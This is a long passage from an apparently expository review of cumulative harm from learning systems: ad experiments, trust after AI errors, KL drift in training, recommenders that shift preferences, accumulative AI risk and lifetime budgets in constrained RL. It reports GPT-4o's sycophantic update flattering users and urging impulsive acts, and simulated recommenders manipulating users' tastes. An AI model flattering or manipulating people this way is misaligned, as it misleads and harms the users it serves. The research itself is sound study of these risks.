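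Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested a longer run of errors by having 131 people classify images with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The share of correct advice fell in stages from 90% to 45% and later recovered. Participants said they trusted the advice less once this share had fallen well below 75%, its level after the first drop. (The article's abstract reverses the direction of this change, but its results section is clear.) When the advice improved, they used it as successfully as before, but their stated trust did not return. A company that measured only how much people used the advice would have concluded that the damage was gone.

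Loss of trust also depends on the type of error and the person. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, trust in a wearable robotic gripper fell while it made recoverable errors and returned to its original level after the errors stopped. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that a robot's apology restored some trust, but people aged 18 to 24 soon lost it again. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* followed clinicians through 21 cases with AI advice. Their trust declined in one series of cases and stayed fairly stable in the other. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey on false statements by chatbots, 49% of participants said such errors had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss.

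These studies provide little evidence about the slow harm that Pandora measured. Han and Ko's experiment took 15 to 20 minutes, and they left out the few people who did not finish. Someone who gives up on an adviser in real life would be the most important case. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* notes the need for longer studies and adds that people may become desensitised to repeated errors. If so, steady trust would be a bad sign. Longer studies exist. In a field study cited in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time although they recognised its imperfections.

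The evidence shows that trust can recover, at least partly, after a short run of errors. A budget for annoyance, unlike one for metal fatigue, could therefore refill slowly. If half of a user's irritation faded each month, the total from a constant monthly dose would level off at twice that dose.

### Which users bear the harm

A limit on the average number of ads can miss harm that is concentrated in a few groups. Pandora's nine test groups together averaged about 3.7 ads an hour, barely more than the control group's 3.6, so the experiment would have met an average limit of four. But three of the groups, with 5.4 million listeners, heard more than four ads an hour, and the highest load was 5.0. Because Pandora never reassigned anyone, the same people heard the extra ads for 21 months.

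Within the heaviest group, the number of ads people heard also varied with advertisers' demand in their city, so group averages hide some differences. The same number of ads can also affect people differently. Listeners aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those aged 13 to 24 to respond to more ads by subscribing, while the younger listeners were more likely to leave.

A company can exploit such differences. Goli and colleagues report that, in the later Pandora study, shifting ads between users could raise subscription profits without lowering overall advertising profits, though this might leave consumers worse off. A limit on the average number of ads would still allow this, because the total need not change.

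The news site has the same problem. Compared with showing only general articles, its best policy raises average clicks from 1.80 to 2.42, but all of the gain goes to enthusiasts. Casual readers, who make up 90% of the audience, drop from 1.00 to 0.88.

Spreading experiments more evenly may or may not reduce the number of people who leave, depending on how users lose patience. Suppose a service plans 5,000 risky recommendations and can give five to each of 1,000 users or a hundred to each of 50. If each recommendation carries a 2% chance that the user leaves, the service loses an average of two users per hundred recommendations it actually makes, either way. Each user's risk of leaving is about 10% if the recommendations are spread across 1,000 users and 87% if they are concentrated on 50. If people instead tolerate ten bad recommendations and leave at the eleventh, the service loses nobody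 by spreading them evenly but loses all 50 users by concentrating them.

### A budget for each user

A per-user budget limits the total cost of the experiments that any one person undergoes:

Σ c ≤ b for every user

where the sum covers all of that person's sessions and b is the budget. In departing bandits, an episode is the whole relationship with one user, so a limit on every episode would be a per-user budget. The usual CMDP limit would not be, because it applies to the average over episodes and therefore over users.

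Pandora's advertisers already used a weaker version, with contracts that capped how many times a listener could hear the same ad in a day or week. Such a cap protects each listener separately, but it resets and doesn't limit the total number of different ads.

If Pandora had limited each listener to 100 extra ads over the whole experiment, someone in the heaviest group who listened for an hour a day would have reached the limit after about 72 days. This would have prevented most of the nearly 900 extra ads they would otherwise have heard. It would also have ended the test when only about 40% of the eventual effect had appeared, if the effect followed the curve above. A limit low enough to prevent slow harm therefore also keeps the company from measuring it. Google's daily groups have the same problem. Choosing new people each day spreads the extra ads thinly, but the lasting change appears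 only in people who see them for months. A company could compromise by setting a higher limit for a small group of informed, paid volunteers, though they might be more patient than ordinary users.

A budget can also make the service worse for the people it protects. If the news site could not risk driving away any casual reader with a specialist article, it would have to show everyone general articles. Casual readers would gain 0.12 clicks each, but enthusiasts would lose more than seven each, because the site could never identify them.

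Per-user budgets also have practical gaps. Google identified its users by cookies, small files stored in a browser. If a budget relied on cookies, a person who deleted them or switched devices would start again with a full allowance. Using the same b for everyone would set it too high for impatient users and too low for patient ones. And per-user budgets don't limit total harm, which can keep growing as long as new users arrive.

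The hardest part is deciding what to count. Ads are easy to count, and a missing click is at least a rough sign of disappointment. With an AI assistant, the harm from a trial may be a wrong answer that the user believes. Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that the user's reaction would often not reveal the error, so the operator would have to check a sample of answers independently before counting them against any user's budget.

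## Slow drift in models and in the people who use them

A learning program can also damage its own behaviour. Each round of training changes the policy slightly, and over many rounds these small changes can add up to a large one, known as drift. The preferences of the people who use the program can drift too. Many training methods limit the size of each update, but this does little to control the total drift.

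### Fifty small updates

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) defines it for a language model as

KL(π, π_ref) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from the policy π, and π_ref is the policy used for comparison. Two identical policies have a divergence of 0. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to give each of its answers, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69.

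*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) introduced an algorithm that improves the policy as much as possible in each update while keeping the KL divergence from the previous policy below a limit δ. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced the CPO algorithm used in the Safety Gym comparisons, adopted the same limit. The limit was meant to make each update more reliable, not to keep the policy near its starting point. The program estimates the benefit of a change from data gathered under the current policy, and that estimate gets worse the further the new policy is from the current one.

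Suppose a robot's policy draws a motor command from a bell curve of fixed width. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) gives the divergence between two such curves as half the square of the shift in their average, measured in standard deviations. A limit of 0.01 per update allows a shift of √0.02, or 0.14 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice. If 50 updates all push the same way, the total shift is 7.07 standard deviations and the divergence from the starting policy is ½ × 7.07², or 25, even though the 50 limits add up to only 0.5. The starting policy would have exceeded the robot's new average command about once in a trillion tries.

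The sum of 0.5 would be right, on average, if the updates went in random directions and partly cancelled out. A limit on each update therefore keeps random drift small but does little to prevent steady drift in one direction, such as when a reward keeps favouring the same change.

### What a fixed anchor gives up

The alternative is to measure the divergence from a fixed reference, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises

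E[ r(x, y) ] − β·KL(π, π_ref)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose each standard deviation of shift earns 1 unit of reward and β is 0.5. After a shift of x standard deviations, the reward minus the penalty is x − 0.25x², which is highest at x = 2. The policy gains nothing by moving further, however many updates the training takes.

How tightly this limits the total depends on the reward. If each standard deviation earned 5 units instead of 1, the best shift would be 10 and the divergence would be 50. A designer who wants a firm limit has to measure the divergence from the starting model and stop training when it gets too high.

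A fixed anchor also holds back useful learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes long training of a small language model on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. Over time, the penalty for diverging from the reference model came to dominate, and the updates shrank. The team therefore replaced the reference several times with a recent copy of the model, which reset the measured divergence to zero. The model kept improving and finished with gains of 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

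Each reset gives the model a fresh allowance, as a new episode does in a CMDP. If a model moves two standard deviations in the same direction in each of four stages, its divergence is 2 from the start of each stage but 32 from the original model.

Other researchers have found the same trade-off. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), on image generators, reports that a strong anchor to the initial model makes training more stable but can slow it down. In *ARMOR* (2026), researchers continued training a mathematics model from its best checkpoint. Its performance quickly deteriorated when they anchored it to the original base model, so they anchored it to the best checkpoint instead.

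*ARMOR* also points out that the penalty rises when the new policy gives answers that the reference would rarely give, but hardly rises when the new policy stops giving answers that the reference gave. Suppose a model adds a warning to 1% of its answers, and training removes the habit completely without changing the relative probabilities of its other answers. The divergence is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01, roughly what the robot's limit allowed in a single update. The total divergence would be just as small if that 1% were the answers that matter most for safety.

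### Distance from the starting model and lost abilities

Whether a KL budget would prevent harm depends on how well divergence predicts it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this for forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. They trained dozens of versions of a language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested them on unrelated tasks. Some versions learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy example answers, and others by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

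The divergence from the starting model explained most of the difference. A curve fitted to it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition network. For the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues could also work out which correct labels required the least divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the divergence matters more than the algorithm. They measured it over the starting model's answers, so their measure includes answers that the new model has dropped, unlike the usual penalty.

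*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. The correlation across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so a straight line would explain only about 27% of the variation, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Each divergence estimate used just 100 examples, which may account for some of the scatter. Even so, a KL budget resembles the robot arm planner that measured wear by how far each joint had turned, because both measure distance even though the damage per unit of distance varies.

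In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked beyond lost skills to changes in behaviour. They trained four small language models on mathematics or programming and measured 15 traits, including truthfulness, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to accept correction. Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by 5.0 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning by 1.5. Under supervised fine-tuning, about as many scores improved as got worse, so drift is not always harmful.

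The changes built up unevenly during supervised training. One model's score for following instructions had fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint and by 11.8 at the last, so most of the loss came early. Sycophancy, the tendency to please users by agreeing with or flattering them, got worse in some runs and then partly recovered, while the model's internal representations kept moving away from their starting point. A team that tested only for sycophancy might have concluded that the model was returning to normal.

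In two of the models, a strong KL penalty cut the average change from 4.68 to 2.29 points. It also undid some of the improvements, because it pulls every behaviour, good or bad, back towards the starting model.

There is less evidence about drift over successive commercial releases. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured how often attempts to draw out harmful answers succeeded against two generations of each of four model families. The success rate rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Two generations per family are too few to distinguish a trend from a single change.

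### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company saw the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

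The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says each change "had looked beneficial individually", but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the thumbs data probably made the shift larger.

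The combined model also generally did well on standard tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's safety tests focused mostly on malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test results were positive. The company later called this the wrong decision.

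Changes that are harmless on their own could combine this way. Suppose the main reward signal takes away 1 point for flattery and each of three new signals adds 0.4. With any one of them, flattery still loses 0.6 points, so testing that change alone would reveal no problem. With all three, flattery gains 0.2 points and training begins to encourage it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no results for the individual changes, so outsiders can't tell whether one of them caused most of the problem.

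The problem therefore accumulated across the parts of one update, but there is little evidence that it accumulated over time. Users got the changes all at once, and the company noticed within days. A test for sycophancy on the finished model could have caught the problem without any record of earlier releases.

The same failure could also happen more slowly. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If a company compared each release only with the one before and accepted a rise of 3 points in some measure of flattery each time, five releases could add 15 points without failing a test. Also comparing each release with a fixed early version would reveal the trend. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which long fine-tuning on harmless data weakened models' resistance to sycophancy,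 so such a trend could develop even without a faulty reward.

The A/B test could also miss effects that build up slowly. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy flattery on the first day but be worse off after a month of it, much as the full effect of extra ads on Pandora's listeners took over a year to appear.

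### Recommenders that change what people want

Recommendation systems can also change their users' tastes. If some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, a system that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to move people towards them. This would look like success on ordinary engagement measures. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating such shifts before a new policy reaches any users.

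Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method infers them from past choices. A neural network takes the lists of items a user has seen, along with what the user picked from each, and estimates the user's current preferences. Training adjusts the network until these estimates predict the next choice well. The predictions rely on a formula that the researchers assume describes how preferences lead to choices.

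The program tests a new policy by simulating its effect on each user. The policy proposes a list, the network predicts what the user would pick, and the program adds that pick to the user's history. It repeats these steps to trace how the user's preferences would change over time.

The researchers then compare the result with "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be harmful. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call natural preference shifts, is how the user's preferences would have developed with random recommendations. The distance from a baseline is

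D = Σₜ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ(safe) ]

where xₜ describes the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences under the new policy, and uₜ(safe) is the preferences under the baseline. Each product gives the value of the item to a person with those preferences. D is large if users enjoy what they pick only because the system has changed them. In training, the program adds the items' value under both baselines to the usual engagement reward, so it discourages large shifts but does not forbid them.

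Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. The table gives each policy's total score over a user's interactions. A short-sighted policy maximises only the immediate response, while a reinforcement learning policy plans ahead.

| Policy | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
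| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning without the penalty got the most engagement by driving users towards one narrow set of preferences. Users ended up choosing items that they would previously, on balance, have disliked. The short-sighted policy caused a weaker shift in the same direction, so a system does not have to plan ahead to change its users.

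With the penalty, the shift was much smaller, but engagement fell by 30%, to less than the short-sighted policy achieved. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, which seems to understate it. The higher scores under the two baselines are unsurprising, since the policy was trained to raise them. The researchers also built the simulation to reward manipulation, and real services may not all do so.

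A real company would have to rely on the estimated preferences, and here the estimates were too favourable. The network estimated the value of the policy without the penalty at 2.05 under natural preferences, when the true value was −1.09, but it still ranked that policy below the penalised one. The method could therefore help a company choose between two policies, but a harmful policy might still fall within a fixed limit on the estimated shift.

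### The choice of baseline

Both baselines have problems. People change their minds for good reasons, and a system that held them to their initial preferences would penalise a reader for discovering a new interest. Random recommendations allow change, but they aren't neutral. If four fifths of a site's videos are about football, a random selection is mostly football. In the simulation, the natural shift was also a drift, in the opposite direction to the one the recommenders caused. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the preferences of someone who could see all the content and choose freely, but nobody can do that.

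A field experiment on the social network X shows that the problem occurs in practice. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes how active US users were randomly assigned to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back by a comparable amount. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

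Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had only turned the algorithm off, and found little effect on political attitudes. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) notes that those studies could not determine whether earlier exposure had already changed people. Someone who has used a feed for years is a poor baseline for measuring what it does. The X study, with nearly 5,000 participants, measured a real but limited shift, and found no significant effect on which party people said they supported.

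### Catastrophe by accumulation

Some philosophers ask the same question about society as a whole. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or irreversible decline. In the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically brought about by a superintelligent system. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could otherwise have survived triggers its collapse.

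Her example is set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and rights violations have each done limited damage, and together they have eroded trust and the ability to cooperate. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, false reports spread unrest, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. The harms reinforce each other, so together they do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.

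Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that it can become irreversible, since those economies largely recovered. She also addresses the objection that nobody could track so many small harms, which she sees as a reason to build better monitoring. She proposes a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share data, alongside central oversight of the most advanced systems.

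*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites her hypothesis and describes a related path, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that people who are losing their jobs or freedoms tend to resist, as English textile workers did by breaking machines in 1811 and Hollywood writers did by striking in 2023. Resistance could slow the damage or turn into a serious conflict.

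This is a strong objection to any scenario of smooth decline, but it is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries and gives reasons why opposition might weaken. People who know AI systems are watching them may keep their dissent to themselves, and governments may answer resistance to surveillance with more surveillance. These reasons explain a decline in political dissent better than why workers would stop striking over lost jobs.

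Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, accepts the distinction and identifies a problem for regulators. Under the precautionary principle, they should avoid choices that carry a high enough chance of very serious harm. If they apply the principle to one AI system at a time, they may never reject any, because each system adds so little risk. If each of 1,000 systems independently carried a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 9.5%, yet a regulator with a threshold of 1% per system would approve them all. Any per-step limit has this weakness, and Vredenburgh points out that it applies to decisive risks too, since each slightly more advanced system adds to the total probability.

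Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose work she was discussing, reply that slow and sudden risks can overlap, since AI systems might accumulate power for a long time and then destroy humanity all at once. They say their model covers both because its time horizon is long enough. A long horizon puts all the harm into one count, like treating a robot's whole life as a single episode, but a regulator can't tell from that count which system should be the last one approved.

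### How far drift resembles fatigue

Vredenburgh's example of a slow build-up, a financial crisis, resembles fatigue. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. They could still borrow from one another when they ran short, so small failures raised no alarm and led to no stricter rules. The system looked sound until a shock exposed how weak it had become, much as a cracked axle carries its normal load until shortly before it breaks.

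Trained models fit the comparison less well, partly because they can fail much faster. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless instructions sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests within five updates. A cumulative limit over months of training would act too late to prevent that, so a model also needs tests after small amounts of training.

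Drift can also reverse, whereas metal does not regain its strength when the load changes direction. A developer can even restore a saved copy of a model, as OpenAI did within about a day. Users cannot be restored this way. They keep the opinions they have formed and have already acted on the advice, so the part of the harm that carries over for them is more like a crack in metal.

The largest difference is that engineers know roughly when a part will fail, because they have broken many similar parts in tests. KL divergence has no equivalent of D = 1, since no particular distance from the starting model marks the point of failure. Kasirzadeh likewise leaves open where the critical thresholds for society lie, and researchers can't find them by testing societies to failure. Vredenburgh suggests adapting the stress tests that central banks use to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock.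 These tests don't require an actual failure, but they are only as good as the model behind them, and Carroll and colleagues' network misjudged even simulated users whose behaviour followed a few simple rules.

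## Budgets that cover the whole of learning

Engineers and doctors have at least rough figures for how much strain a gear or a heart can take, so they can set a lifetime budget, which developers cannot do for a drifting model. Several published methods can enforce such a budget, though most were applied to one episode at a time, with the count restarted for each.

### Learning until a resource runs out

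*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) adds budgets to the multi-armed bandit problem. Each trial of an option, or arm, brings a reward and uses up some of one or more resources. Each resource has a budget for the whole of learning, and learning stops as soon as the total use of any resource exceeds its budget. For example, a shop testing prices loses an item with every sale, so testing a low price uses up stock as well as time. For a robot, the resource could be the life of a gear.

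With several budgets, a mixture of arms can earn much more than any single arm. Suppose there are d resources, each with a budget of B, and d arms that each earn 1 per trial and use one unit of a different resource. A learner that sticks to one arm earns B in total, while one that rotates through all the arms earns d·B. The algorithm therefore has to find the combination of arms that makes the best use of all the budgets.

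One of the paper's two algorithms gives each resource a weight and raises it as the learner uses that resource. For each arm, the algorithm assumes the highest reward and the lowest resource use that are plausible given the trials so far. It then picks the arm with the highest ratio of reward to weighted resource use. An arm with few trials has a wide range of plausible values, so the algorithm tends to try it. More data narrows the range, and the algorithm stops choosing wasteful arms. This optimism helps learning, but it also means assuming that an unfamiliar movement causes little wear until the robot has tried it.

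Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm's regret compared with the best policy for someone who knew all the arms beforehand is at most

√(m·OPT) + OPT·√(m/B)

where m is the number of arms, OPT is the total reward of that best policy, and B is the smallest budget, measured in units of the most that one trial can use. Badanidiyuru and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The work is purely theoretical and includes no experiments.

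With ten arms, the second term is 10% of OPT for a budget of 1,000 worst-case trials and 1% for a budget of 100,000. In simulations of the walking robot Leo, ε-greedy exploration wore out the first gear in 4.4 minutes, or about ten episodes of 25 seconds. If each episode is one trial of a gait, the budget is about ten trials. With ten gaits to compare, the second term is about as large as OPT, so the guarantee would hold even if the learner earned no reward.

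### One total for all episodes

Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, extend the idea to tasks with many steps, and mention robot wear as one reason for limits. Their learner has a hard budget B for all K episodes of training together. Before each episode, it builds a model of the task from its data, again assuming high rewards and low resource use where data are scarce. It then finds the policy that earns the most while using, on average, no more than

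(1 − ε)·B/K

per episode. The fraction ε is a margin for estimation errors and bad luck. With high probability, the total stays within B. The learner can also sit out an episode at no cost, as a robot can by standing still.

The method stays close to the best policy as long as the budget B grows slightly faster than √K, where K is the number of episodes. An earlier method needed B to grow at about K^(2/3). For 10,000 episodes, these are 100 and 464, ignoring constants. But the constants are large. In a grid world with 100 squares, four moves and episodes of 30 steps, the guarantee would need about a billion episodes to cover any budget low enough to restrict the learner, and a robot's gears would wear out long before that.

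Brantley and colleagues tested their approach on two small grid worlds. In one, a Mars rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks, and in the other, an agent pushes a box while keeping it out of corners. Their program learned from far fewer episodes than the methods it was compared with and used less of the restricted resource overall. But these tests used the version that limits average use per episode, so they provide little evidence of how well the hard limit on total use works in practice.

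A knapsack budget can also cover a single episode instead of the whole of learning. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020), each episode has its own knapsack, and exceeding the budget ends only that episode.

### Letting the policy observe what is left

A policy that cannot observe its remaining budget has to be too cautious throughout or risk overspending. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, therefore add a number z to the state. It starts at the budget d and changes with each cost c:

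z ← (z − c)/γ

where γ is the discount factor for costs. Once z is below zero, every step brings a large penalty in place of the usual reward. Any standard learning algorithm can then train on the modified task.

With γ = 1, z is the remaining budget. With a lower γ, whatever remains is divided by γ at each step, so it grows. If z is 100 and γ is 0.99, one unit of damage leaves (100 − 1)/0.99 = 100, so the robot could do that much damage at every step forever. A lifetime budget for wear therefore needs γ = 1, which Sootla and colleagues used in their experiments.

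Sootla and colleagues trained three standard algorithms this way to swing up a simulated pendulum with a budget of 30 per episode. The finished policies stayed within the budget in every test episode, while CPO and the algorithms that adjust a penalty λ sometimes exceeded it. In Safety Gym, with a budget of 20, a few episodes still exceeded the budget, and the average reward was lower than with the older methods. They acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent policies from exceeding the budget during training.

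Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, remove actions that are expected to exceed the budget instead of penalising them. For each state and action, their program estimates Q, the lowest average future cost that any policy could achieve after that action. If Q is higher than the remaining budget, the policy cannot take the action. This can rule out an action that has a low cost itself but leads to states where high costs are hard to avoid.

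Chance complicates this rule. Suppose a robot has 10 units left and considers a move that costs 2. Afterwards it will need at least 4 more units or at least 12, with equal probability. The average total is 2 + 8 = 10, so the move passes. But if luck is bad, the robot has 8 units left and needs 12. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a softer budget, which without discounting is

new budget = V(next state) + (old budget − Q)

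where V is the lowest average cost still to come. Here the new budget is 12 after bad luck and 4 after good luck. Average cost stays within the limit, but the unlucky robot spends 14 in total. For a gear that breaks at 10, that is no protection.

Brahmanage and Kumar's program learns from recorded data, so training does no further damage. Across three groups of simulated tasks, 38 in all, its average costs were 57%, 67% and 81% of the limit. Costs varied widely, though, and in one task the mean was 79% of the limit with a reported deviation of 210 percentage points. With recorded ship movements in the Singapore Strait, it completed 88% of simulated voyages, compared with 73% for the best competing program.

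### What changes when the count never resets

All these remaining-budget methods reset the count after each episode. If z carried over instead, a robot that finished one episode with z = 60 would start the next at 60 rather than d. Total wear would then stay within the original budget, as long as the program blocked every action that might take z below zero. A penalty for exceeding the budget isn't enough, because the learner receives it only after that happens, when the gear is already broken.

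The goal of learning has to change too. A policy that maximises the reward of the current episode gains nothing by saving budget for the next one, so it may use all 60 units in that episode. To spread the budget out, it would have to maximise the reward over all remaining episodes and observe roughly how many there are. A simpler option is to release the budget in portions.

If the count never resets, a robot would also reach a nearly empty budget without having practised for it. It could first practise with full and nearly empty budgets in simulation, then start work with a real budget that only falls. Sootla and colleagues trained policies on starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and these policies kept to budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only on a budget of 60. The planner in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin,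 Tang and colleagues, 2023) also accepts a new budget at any time without retraining.

Newer work still limits cost per episode rather than over the whole of learning. The learner in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) improves over a series of episodes on an unfamiliar task after its main training is over. The cost limit applies to each episode separately, although the same machine would have to withstand the whole series. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts each cost from a remaining budget, but only within an episode. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the expected cost of every training episode within a limit, but notes that a particular run may exceed it.

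### An allowance for each step

A remaining budget can also set a limit for the very next action. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, calculates

allowance = (B − C)/(T − t)

where C is the cost so far and T − t is the number of steps left. (The paper adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A second factor lowers the allowance in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If an action would cost more than the allowance, a fallback action replaces it.

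In four driving simulations, this shield cut a trained policy's average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. The baseline was the same policy without the shield, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the budget formula. A fixed limit with the same fallback might have done nearly as well. The cost count also restarts at zero in every episode.

Under the shield's formula, the basic allowance can't fall as long as every action stays within it, although Tomashevskiy describes the shield as growing stricter as it uses up the budget. With 100 units for 100 steps, the allowance is 1. If the first action uses 1 unit, the next allowance is 99/99, which is still 1. If it uses 0.4, the allowance rises to 99.6/99. The allowance falls only if no fallback fits within it or the cost estimates are wrong.

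If this rule holds at every step, total wear cannot exceed the lifetime budget B. But the rule gives a beginner the smallest allowance, although beginners do the most damage. It also works badly when wear comes in sudden blows. A full run of Leo's simulation had 900,000 steps, so the first allowance would be about a millionth of a gear. If the robot then did no damage for 10,000 steps, the allowance would rise by only about 1%, because the savings would be spread over all the remaining steps. The shield might block a reversal that the robot needed to avoid falling, even with almost all of the gear's life unused.

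### Limits that hold at every moment

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the total cost to stay within B at every step with certainty:

P( c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ B for every step k ) = 1

Checking every step matters if some actions restore the budget. A car with a 10-litre tank can't use 16 litres before refuelling, even if refuelling would bring its net use back under 10. Wear on a gear that nobody replaces only increases, so checking the final total is enough.

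The method adds the total cost so far to the state. Starting from a total of zero, it lists every combination of state and total that the agent could reach by taking only actions that can't exceed the budget, even in the worst case. An ordinary algorithm can then find the best policy within this set without having to enforce the budget separately.

The set of possible totals can be enormous. If each step offers two choices and every sequence of choices gives a different total, 15 steps can produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768 totals and 100 steps about 10³⁰. When an agent can either accept or skip an item with some value and weight at each step, its task is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. With two budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard.

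Rounding makes the problem manageable. If the program rounds each cost down to a multiple of a small unit, many totals become equal, and the true total can exceed the budget by at most a known amount. Reducing the planning budget by that amount restores the guarantee. However, even a slightly smaller budget may rule out the only manoeuvre that makes a task possible.

McMahan and Zhu tested this on the knapsack problem itself. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. The approximate method, which could overrun the budget by up to 10%, handled 100 steps in two seconds, and its running time grew roughly with the cube of the number of steps. At that rate, a problem as long as Leo's 900,000 steps would take about 46,000 years. Making one decision per 25-second episode would reduce the problem to 1,200 decisions, which would take about an hour. The hardness result is therefore a reason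 to keep a lifetime count in coarse units rather than give it up.

The budget in these tests covers one episode, and McMahan and Zhu leave open how to learn such a policy without exceeding the budget while learning it. To rule out actions that might exceed the budget, a robot must already know the most damage each action could do.

### Leo with one gear and a thousand falls

Simulations of the robot Leo show how budgets affect the choice of exploration method. Suppose Leo has one set of gears and its body can survive 1,000 falls. In the table, falls are assumed to come at a steady rate throughout each 500-minute run. Learning stops when either budget runs out.

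| Exploration | Minutes per gear | Minutes per 1,000 falls | Learning stops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 4.4 | 142 | 4.4 minutes |
| PADA-2 | 73 | 169 | 73 minutes |
| PADA | 339 | 98 | 98 minutes |
| OU-PADA | 378 | 40 | 40 minutes |
| 64 minutes of PADA, 59 of PADA-2 | – | – | 123 minutes |

A minute of ε-greedy exploration wears the gears as much as 77 minutes of PADA, but falls stop PADA early. Combining PADA with PADA-2, which wears the gears faster but leads to fewer falls, gives 25% more learning time than PADA alone. Mixtures have the same advantage in knapsack bandits. However, longer practice doesn't necessarily mean better walking.

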